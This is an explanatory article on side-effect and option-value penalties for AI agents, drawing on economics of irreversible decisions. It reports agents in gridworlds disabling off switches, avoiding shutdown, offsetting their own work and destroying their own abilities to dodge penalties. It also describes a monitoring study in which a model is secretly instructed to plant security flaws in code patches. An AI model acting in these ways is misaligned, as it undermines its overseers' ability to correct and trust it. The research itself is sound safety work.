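# Penalizing lost option value when agents can destroy their own options

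## What does it mean to charge an agent for lost options?

A charge on lost options is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward when the agent's actions reduce the options that it or someone else has, meaning the things they could still choose to do later. An action is irreversible if it removes an option permanently or is impractical to undo. AI safety researchers developed these charges in the late 2010s, mostly in small simulated worlds, to guard against damage that no designer had thought to forbid. They are one kind of side-effect penalty, which charges an agent for changes its task did not call for. Since the 1960s, environmental economists have studied the closely related question of how much someone deciding whether to dam a river or clear a forest should weigh the chance of later wanting it back.

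### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker and earns the most reward when the reward has no term for the vase.

Researchers model a situation like this as a sequence of decisions. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the robot does in one step, even if it does nothing. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts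 at 90 per cent and one two steps away at 81 per cent. The *value* of a state is the discounted total reward the robot can expect from that state onwards if it follows the best policy.

Suppose that delivering the box earns 10 points and that each move of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%. The straight route takes two moves, the first of which breaks the vase, and the detour takes three. The straight route is then worth 10 × 0.81 = 8.1 points and the detour 10 × 0.729 = 7.29, so the robot breaks the vase to gain 0.81 points. A penalty applied when the vase breaks is also discounted by one move, so any penalty above 0.9 points lowers the straight route's value by more than 0.81 and makes the detour the better choice.

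A penalty for lost options can still allow damage that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with making an omelette. An agent can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. A penalty of the right size is larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large reward for the omelette.

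### Why not list the harms?

Breaking the vase was easy to penalize because someone had thought of it. The robot might also short out an electrical socket or gouge the wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that any designer could identify and penalize every such disruption. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by splitting the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. Designers find the task part fairly easy to specify, since they built the agent for that task. They leave things out of the environment part because it has to cover everything the agent might disturb along the way.

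People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so the environment part consists largely of things to leave alone. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation of it. This reasoning is sounder for a furnished office than for a house on fire, where no one wants to preserve the present state.

Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state will resist all change, including change that people make. The penalty also depends on arbitrary choices in how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan may count as a constant feature of the room or as something that is always changing. Penalizing lost options instead avoids some of these problems. Moving a chair removes almost no options, because anybody can put it back, while smashing a vase removes every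 option that requires the vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a puzzle built on this difference. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the short route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never recover it, but on a longer route it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it back.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a more principled reason to care about options. They define a negative side effect as a loss of potential value under the designer's true objective, which the agent does not know. In their model, the human reveals that objective at some later step, and the agent must act on a range of guesses until then. They prove that the best policy in the meantime balances the average reward across the objectives the agent considers possible against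 how well the agent could do, on average, once it learns the true objective. If the human has a fixed chance *p* of revealing the objective at each step, the weights on these two quantities are 1 − *p* and *p*. The agent is like a restaurant that prepares to cook a range of dishes before opening because it does not know what the first customer will order.

If the human never communicates with the agent, the second quantity drops out and the agent does best by maximising the average reward. So in this model, the only reason to preserve options is that the agent may learn something later.

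### The valley

Economists reached the same structure through disputes over dams. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) recounts the one over Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite. In 1906, San Francisco asked the federal government for permission to flood the valley for its water supply, and it won after seven years. Gifford Pinchot, the forester who argued the city's case in Congress, weighed the benefit to the city against the advantage of leaving the valley wild, but he did not count people's love of wilderness. The economist John Krutilla later objected to that omission. He argued that if people prefer a valley undeveloped, their preference is as economic as any other, so flooding the valley has a cost that should be counted.

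Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, applied the argument to a proposed hydroelectric project in Hells Canyon. Their model assumes that developed land can never return to its preserved state. Building can therefore be a mistake even when today's benefits exceed today's costs, if people would soon want to undo it. In Hells Canyon, they expected the benefits of hydropower to shrink as rival technologies improved, and the demand for wilderness to grow. Under those trends, the model implied that the project should be built immediately or not at all.

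That calculation used expected trends. Often nobody yet knows what a wild place is worth, though people may find out later. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of a wild grass related to corn, which botanists had found in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. The grass is perennial, whereas farmers have to replant corn every year. A successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year, by an estimate that Fisher and Krutilla call highly conjectural. If the area had been developed before botanists found the grass, nobody would have known that this possible benefit had been lost.

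A hypothetical example shows how such uncertainty affects a decision. An agency can dam a valley now or later, and the dam would be permanent. A dam built now yields 20 in this period and 60 in the next. The wild valley yields 5 in this period, and in the next it will turn out to be worth either 110 or nothing, with equal probability.

| Plan | Present period | Next period (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
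| Dam now | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Preserve for ever | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Wait, then decide with no new information | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Wait, find out, then decide | 5 | 85 | 90 |

An agency that compares only the top two rows builds the dam. Waiting, shown in the last row, is better than both because the agency can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 110 and build if it turns out to be worth nothing.

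*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) extends this reasoning to irreversible digital acts, such as executing a large trade, and concludes that systems designed to maximise expected value will commit too early. This conclusion is too broad, because waiting has the higher expected value in the valley example. The error comes from comparing acting now only with never acting, which a planner avoids if it accounts for what it may learn later.

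### Three quantities with one name

Economists have used "option value" for at least three different things, and they give different numbers.

The oldest meaning of option value is what people would pay to keep a good available. *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (Weisbrod, 1964) applies this idea to national parks, hospitals and urban transit, which people use rarely or unpredictably and which may be costly or impossible to bring back once shut down. Someone who has never visited a park might still pay a little each year to be able to go, and entrance fees don't collect that money. Environmental economics has since given the term a narrower, technical sense. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the gap between the most a person would pay now, before knowing how things will turn out, and the benefit that person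 can expect on average. The gap arises from people's dislike of risk, and it can be negative.

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to use later information, given that the agency postpones the dam. It does not depend on risk aversion. The idea goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and to work by Claude Henry in the same year. In the made-up valley, quasi-option value is the difference between the last two rows of the table, 90 − 65 = 25.

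Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, values a firm's option to delay building a factory. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, investing today is worth $300, while waiting a year and investing only if the price has risen is worth $386. The option to wait is worth the difference, $86, and a firm that invests today gives it up. Economists call this the Dixit-Pindyck option value, after the book that Pindyck later wrote with Avinash Dixit. It is the value of being able to act now or later, after learning more, minus the value of having to act now or never. In the valley, the option value is 90 − 80 = 10.

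So the same valley has a quasi-option value of 25 and a Dixit-Pindyck option value of 10. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out how the two are related. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the agency has decided to wait, whereas the Dixit-Pindyck value measures what waiting adds over the best plan available without waiting. They are easy to confuse. The OECD's chapter describes quasi-option value as the value of information gained by delay, but its formula gives 10 in this valley, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value. A designer who borrows "option value" from economics without checking which one it is could be off by a factor of two and a half.

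### Whose options?

The agency in the valley decides on behalf of other people, whose options are at stake. Even then, how to count those options is open to dispute. Krutilla (1967) observed that if each decision about a river follows the majority's taste and removes one more chance to canoe in white water, the minority will eventually have no rivers left to canoe, although no single decision looked unreasonable. Krutilla wanted tastes to count in proportion to how many people hold them and how strongly.

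The gap is wider for artificial agents because the usual penalties measure what the agent itself could still achieve. Amodei and colleagues regard avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, which is what people care about. An agent's options are also a proxy, and they can increase as everyone else's decrease, or vice versa.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small example set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish travels along the belt towards a hungry customer, who will eat it if it arrives. The agent has to reach a certain square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. If the designer penalizes the agent whenever it can no longer return to its starting state, the agent keeps its options open by taking the dish off the belt, which deprives the customer of a meal. It does this because no action can bring the sushi back once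 the customer has eaten it.

The conflict can be more serious than in the lunch example. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that tries to preserve its own ability to pursue goals may stop people from correcting it, or may wander so far away that they can no longer easily reach it. People may also prefer an agent with fewer options. Amodei and colleagues would prefer a cleaning robot to leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. The robot can do less without the bucket, which is better for the owners of the electronics.

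### A charge that the agent can change

An agent that controls its own options also partly controls any penalty that depends on them. Amodei and colleagues noticed this in 2016 while discussing a penalty on *empowerment*, a measure of how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. A robot beside an intact vase can leave it whole or break it. Once the vase is broken, only one outcome remains, so the robot has less empowerment. A robot penalized for its empowerment might therefore break the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

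Penalizing a robot for losing options, rather than for holding them, discourages it from breaking a vase, but can also give it a reason to destroy its own abilities. Suppose a robot works all day among shelves of vases, and its designer penalizes every change in its ability to carry them. If its gripper fails in the first minute, the robot is penalized once. After that it cannot carry any vase, whole or broken, so knocking one over with its wheels changes nothing the designer measures and incurs no penalty. If that single penalty is smaller than the total it would otherwise face over the day, a robot that plans ahead and can still do its job without the gripper has a reason to break the gripper itself. The owner then has a broken robot, and the penalty no longer protects the vases.

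## How do side-effect penalties measure lost options?

Nearly all side-effect penalties have the same form. At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus a weight times a measure of change:

total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline)

The *baseline* is the state that the designer compares with the current state. The measure *d* is how much the two states differ, and the weight *β* (*λ* in some papers) converts that difference into points of task reward. Krakovna and colleagues argued for judging the baseline and the measure separately, because a poor baseline and a poor measure cause different kinds of bad behaviour.

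A made-up world with one vase is small enough to work through by hand. The vase is on a shelf, on the floor or broken. In one step, a robot can move it between the shelf and the floor or break it in either place, and nobody can mend it. The vase starts on the shelf and would stay there if the robot did nothing, so for now the baseline is the vase on the shelf.

### Counting what the robot can still reach

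Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of one state from another as the discount factor raised to the number of steps on the quickest route, or zero if there is no route. (Where chance plays a part, they take the expected value under the best policy.) With a discount factor of 0.9, the reachabilities in the vase world are:

| From | To shelf | To floor | To broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
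| Floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Broken | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplest penalty is *unreachability*, which is one minus the reachability of the baseline. The penalty is 0.1 if the robot moves the vase to the floor and 1 if it breaks the vase. Because 1 is the maximum, breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. If the task requires some irreversible act, this penalty gives the robot no reason to choose the least damaging one.

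*Relative reachability* averages the loss over every state in the world:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline → *s*) − *R*(current → *s*), 0)

Here *R* is reachability. Moving the vase to the floor reduces the reachability of only the shelf state, by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.033. Breaking the vase reduces the reachability of the shelf state by 1 and of the floor state by 0.9, so the penalty is 1.9 ÷ 3 = 0.633, nineteen times as large. Without discounting, there would be no penalty for moving the vase, because the robot can always put it back.

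Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a different idea and arrive at the same numbers. They reason that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. So they give the agent a bonus for being able to complete a future task, drawn at random, where each possible task is to reach one particular state. An agent that simply collected this bonus would try to keep every task achievable, even those that would have become impossible without it. To prevent this, they add an imaginary twin that does nothing during the current task. Agent and twin then both head for the goal, and the bonus arrives only when the slower of them gets there. In a world without chance, the formula is:

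bonus = *β* × *D* × sum over tasks *i* of *F*(*i*) × *γ*^max(*n*, *n′*)

*F*(*i*) is the probability of drawing task *i*, *γ* is the discount factor, and *n* and *n′* are the numbers of steps that the agent and the twin need. *D* is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* before that. In the vase world, with *β* = 1, equally likely tasks and the current task finished, the bonus is 0.933 with the vase on the shelf, 0.9 with it on the floor and 0.3 with it broken. The robot therefore loses 0.033 by moving the vase and 0.633 by breaking it, the same as under relative reachability. The two methods create the same incentives in any deterministic world.

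Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of *auxiliary goals*, which nobody wants it to pursue and which serve only to measure what it could still achieve. Its *attainable value* on a goal is the most it could expect to score if it pursued that goal from now on. The penalty adds up how far an action shifts these values, compared with doing nothing:

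penalty = sum of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| ÷ sum of *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

*Q*ᵢ is the attainable value on goal *i* after the action, and the division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the goals' scores. For example, a robot might have three auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point for getting the vase into one of its three states. If an action's attainable values are those of the state it leads to, we can read them from the table, and doing nothing leaves a total of 2.8. Moving the vase to the floor lowers one value by 0.1 and raises another by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.071. Breaking it lowers two values by 1 and 0.9 and raises the third by 0.1, so the penalty is 2.0 ÷ 2.8 = 0.714. The last 0.1 penalizes the robot for getting closer to the goal of having a broken vase.

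The auxiliary goals don't have to be sensible, and Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. The hope, as Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the right one.

All these formulas measure how large a change is, not whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It will prefer a reaction with a little toxic waste to one with a lot of harmless waste, and changing the penalty's weight does not help. A designer could count some states or goals more heavily, but would then have to specify what matters across the whole environment, which the penalty was meant to avoid. The formulas also count only the agent's own options; *Be Considerate* (2021) notes this about the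 future-task bonus.

### Why AUP charges for gains

Turner and colleagues designed AUP to penalize gains in an agent's capability as well as losses, because an agent might otherwise avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that someone will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can score nothing on any goal, so hiding in the factory raises its attainable value on almost all of them. AUP gives the agent a large penalty for that increase, which a penalty on losses alone would not cover.

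Krakovna and colleagues tested two penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility, in a small grid where the agent could disable its off switch. They compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. With either penalty, the agent disabled the switch when only losses counted and left it alone when gains counted too. Whether a penalty counts only losses or all changes is therefore a separate choice from whether it measures reachable states or achievable goals.

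Penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome. If the system in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on all change would give the system a reason not to use it.

### Compared with what?

The starting state is the obvious baseline, but in a world that changes by itself it gives the agent an incentive for *interference*, which means stopping changes the agent did not cause. When Krakovna and colleagues used this baseline in the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish under both relative reachability and attainable utility. It did not take the dish under simple unreachability, but only because nothing could restore the starting state, so the agent received the maximum penalty whatever it did.

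Designers can instead compare the world with how it would be had the agent done nothing since the start. The customer then eats the sushi in both versions, so the agent has nothing to gain by taking it. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a vase is travelling along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase is broken in the baseline and the agent is penalized at every step for the difference. In the one-vase world, a robot that earns a single reward for putting the vase on the floor is penalized 0.033 at every step afterwards, or about 0.67 over twenty steps, and it can end the penalty by returning the vase to the shelf.

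Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. The agent now receives a penalty only once for each change, and putting the vase back adds another 0.033. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in a revised version of their paper.

A baseline that resets at each step can miss delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and when it lands, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the designer simulates the agent doing nothing further from both the current state and the baseline, then compares the two futures.

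The penalty can depend heavily on whether it compares an action with doing nothing for one step or with continuing to do nothing. In an example from *Conservative Agency*, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and its one auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch now is worth 10 points. Doing nothing now is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty before scaling is 1. If the comparison is instead with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, the rollout ends in shutdown and the penalty rises to 10.

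Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that has to go to a shop. Once it opens the front door, the wind will knock over a vase in the house unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The baseline also stops counting damage the agent has done to itself, so the same problem arises when an agent restricts its own options.

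Closing the door is a welcome kind of offsetting, so the 2020 paper recommends returning to the baseline of inaction since the start. It also recommends rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that the agent has no reason to undo the result. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also outweigh the harm that the finished state causes. Second, many tasks have no clear end. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that nobody had yet found a baseline that allows welcome offsetting while preventing the unwanted kind.

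Doing nothing may not be safe either. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so an agent judged against that outcome receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Rollouts have a similar problem, since an agent that simulates a jump followed by inaction can't plan its landing. Chance also makes the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the visitor knock it over if that is going to happen, but otherwise should avoid breaking it. The penalty should therefore compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular day. Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to calculate this outside a simulation.

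### Choosing the weight

Suppose the robot can earn 1 point by moving the vase to the floor, which its owner wants, or save itself 1 point of effort by breaking it. With relative reachability and the stepwise baseline, the robot gains from moving the vase but not from breaking it if the penalty weight is between 1.6 and 30. With AUP, the range is 1.4 to 14. Both ranges give the designer a wide choice of weights.

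The range of useful weights can be much narrower in larger worlds. Lindner and colleagues warn that these weights may be few and hard to find safely. Designers often start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent becomes useful. If they lower it in steps that are too large, the agent can go straight from idle to harmful. This is hardest to avoid where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Almost anything the agent does there changes the world a great deal, so a weight low enough to let it act may also be low enough to let it do damage.

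For AUP, scaling at least makes it possible to find the upper limit on the penalty weight, *λ*. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal earns the agent a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which it can score nothing on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1, and the net reward is 1 − *λ*. If *λ* is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

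### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three measures. They trained a simple learning agent, which stored its estimates in a table, for 10,000 episodes per run and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two. In the puzzle where the agent can push a box into a corner, relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, but unreachability scored 0 with every baseline because moving the box in either direction incurred the maximum penalty. With the conveyor-belt vase, every measure did well under the stepwise baseline, while discounted relative reachability measured from inaction since the start scored 0.

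These scores show how well each penalty performs with a well-chosen weight. The researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true standard, which the agent never saw. A designer who could compute that standard for a real task would have little need for a penalty.

Turner and colleagues changed one feature of AUP at a time. They used five gridworlds, each with a different unwanted act: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Completing the task earned 1 point, and the unwanted act led to a 2-point deduction that the agent did not see. The main tests used 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67.

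| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction since the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, no rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
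| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The table tests an early form of relative reachability, which penalizes only losses and uses inaction since the start as its baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for measuring goals rather than states. They found that five random goals were enough to protect the crate. Their explanation is that attainable values tend to rise and fall together, so an action that damages one goal usually damages many.

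In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus on similar puzzles and on a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing game, in which the agent collects coins and may wedge boxes against walls as it does so. With exact calculations, the agent with the imaginary twin caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. Without the twin, it interfered with the sushi in every episode. Another agent was rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state. Collecting a coin made that return impossible, so the agent wedged every box, two out of two and three out of three, as did an agent with no penalty.

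The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural network that estimated the bonus could handle the puzzle, but the agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three without a penalty.

### A larger test in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) released *SafeLife 1.0*, a harder set of environments. They judged that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain cells. Green cells earn nothing, and disturbing them counts as a side effect.

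In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to collect the network's training views, and spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue the auxiliary goal. For most tasks, it then trained on the task itself for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The gradual increase was important because an agent that faces a heavy penalty too early learns to do nothing.

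The researchers compared the AUP agent with an agent that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty. In the task with cells that appear at random, the AUP agent earned 111 per cent of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused 39 per cent of its side effects. In the easiest building task, it caused 28 per cent of the side effects. The gains were smaller elsewhere. When there were more green cells, the AUP agent caused 63 per cent of the side effects and earned less reward, and in the removal task it still caused three quarters of the side effects.

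A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its initial state, prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks where little changed on its own. But it also reduced the agent's reward more than AUP did, and in the task where cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

Turner and colleagues explain AUP's advantage with a bound. If the agent can travel between two states in at most *k* steps in either direction, then for any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the values it can attain from the two states differ by at most (1 − *γ*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *γ*). With the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this bound is 1 for a change the agent can undo in one step, about 8.8 for one that takes ten steps to undo, and about 33 for an irreversible change. The agent therefore incurs a fairly small penalty for pushing crates around if it can push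 them back.

The test was limited because the researchers mostly evaluated agents in the environments they had trained in. Raising the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds.

### A weight that adjusts itself

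Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from May 2026, address the choice of weight directly. They also drop the calculation of attainable values, which is impractical for an agent built on a large language model. In their method, called Calibrated Collective Oversight, a main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score, *U*. One of the actions is a cautious default. A group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, also scores every action. The penalty has the same shape as AUP's:

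penalty = sum over overseers of |score of the action − score of the default|

The system takes the action with the highest *U* − *λ* × penalty, and chooses the default if there is a tie. It then observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action was harmful, and updates the weight:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*)

The designer chooses *α*, the acceptable long-run rate of harm, and *η*, the step size. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so the weight holds steady when one action in twenty does harm.

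The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. After *T* decisions, the average loss equals *α* plus the total change in *λ* divided by *ηT*. The weight cannot rise for ever. Above some threshold, the penalty outweighs any advantage in utility, the system always takes the default, and the default causes no loss by assumption. The average loss is therefore at most

*α* + ((threshold − starting weight) ÷ *η* + 1) ÷ *T*

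If the threshold were 3, the weight started at zero and *η* were 0.3, the excess over the target would be at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 0.37 after 3,000, even if an adversary chose the situations.

The guarantee's assumptions matter more than its arithmetic. The overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, because a harmful action with zero penalty can't be blocked by giving the penalty more weight. The system must also learn afterwards whether each action did harm. Delayed reports and random errors weaken the guarantee only temporarily, but a judge who consistently misses some of the harm leaves an excess that never shrinks.

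Replacing AUP's values with overseers' scores also changes what the penalty measures. AUP's values describe what an agent could still do, but an overseer's rating of a piece of code may not. The absolute difference is also harder to justify here, because it penalizes an action that every overseer prefers to the default as much as one they all rate equally far below it. If ten overseers rate the default at 0.6 and a second action at 0.8, the penalty is 2, the same as if they had rated the second action at 0.4.

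Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, with low, medium and high effort, and the low-effort patch was the default. Half the time, on average, the model had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project.

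| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but the benefit was modest. Accepting a flaw in one patch out of twenty raised the share of solved problems by 2.3 percentage points. Always choosing the medium-effort patch would have avoided all the planted flaws, but the main results do not include a solve rate for that rule.

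The calibration held up well in other tests. With GPT-5.4 as the main agent and a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 7.1 per cent with one overseer and 4.7 per cent with ten. When the chance of a planted flaw rose from 20 to 80 per cent partway through a test, the system's rate was 6.1 per cent during the period of higher risk, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2 per cent.

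In MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that records unethical choices, a target of 10 per cent cut violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent in one game and from 30 to 8.2 per cent in another. Average reward fell from 54 to 49 in the first and from 435 to 332 in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and judged which choices were violations, so these rates depend on its judgement.

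A direct comparison with AUP used a grid where eight species become common in summer and scarce in winter, and where the agent harms any that live in a cell it enters. Here the overseers' scores were true attainable values. The agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with a fixed weight of 0.2, at almost the same rate of harmful steps, about 22.5 per cent. In a summer test, total harm was 61 with the adjustable weight and 88 with the fixed one. In winter, the adjustable weight led to more harm, 55 against 19, because the weight fell and the agent explored further.

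The winter result comes from the update rule, which lowers the weight after every harmless step until the agent starts to use up its allowance of harm. That may be acceptable if someone can repair the harm later. But it is a poor way to protect an option that the agent can destroy only once, because the weight rises only after the loss. Overman and Bayati accept that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, for which they recommend separate monitoring of individual actions.

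## When does an agent gain by destroying its own options?

An agent may destroy one of its own options because of the penalty its designer added to protect that option. Stuart Armstrong explained why in a series of posts in 2020. The series began as a reply to *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, in which Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), compared the baselines a designer could choose.

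Penalties such as AUP and relative reachability measure what an agent could do if it dropped its task and pursued some other goal. As the agent works, it moves closer to some things and further from others, so what it could do keeps changing, and these changes add to its penalty. If the agent first makes itself unable to pursue the other goal, what it could do stops changing and the penalties stop too. The agent loses nothing it was going to use, because it never intended to pursue that goal.

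A *self-restriction* is any act by which an agent removes some of its own future options. Destroying an option is the extreme case, and blocking it for a few minutes is a mild one.

### The red button and the blue button

Armstrong's example, from *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (Armstrong, 2020), is a robot on a grid with two buttons. The robot earns a reward *r* the first time it stands on the blue button. The red button supplies the only auxiliary goal, which would pay *p* the first time the robot stood there. From a square *n* steps from the red button, the robot's attainable value on that goal is *p* × *γ*^*n*, where *γ* is the discount factor. With the stepwise inaction baseline, moving from *n* steps away to *m* steps away costs the difference:

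penalty = *p* × |*γ*^*n* − *γ*^*m*|

Two routes lead to the blue button. The short route takes eight moves, and brings the robot from seven steps away from the red button to three, then back to seven. On the way in, the penalties are *p*(*γ*^6 − *γ*^7), *p*(*γ*^5 − *γ*^6) and so on, and when we add them up the middle terms cancel, leaving *p*(*γ*^3 − *γ*^7). The way out costs the same again. The long route takes 46 moves and leads the robot from seven steps away to thirty and back. Armstrong discounts the reward but adds up the penalties undiscounted, so the totals are:

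short route = *r* × *γ*^8 − 2*p*(*γ*^3 − *γ*^7)

long route = *r* × *γ*^46 − 2*p*(*γ*^7 − *γ*^30)

Armstrong then lets the robot bar itself from moving south for a number of turns, an action that takes no time. This makes the red button harder to reach, so the robot immediately incurs a penalty. It can then take the short route without further penalty. Being closer to the red button no longer helps the robot reach it, because the robot would have to wait for the ban to end anyway.

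For example, suppose *γ* is 0.8, *r* is 2, *p* is 1, the red button is three squares south of the midpoint of the short route, and the ban lasts twelve turns. The agent can then reach the red button soonest by walking to the midpoint, waiting, and going south three times, which takes fifteen turns. The single penalty is 0.8^7 − 0.8^15 = 0.175.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
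| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.336 | 0.605 | −0.269 |
| Long route | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Ban moves south, then short route | 0.336 | 0.175 | 0.161 |

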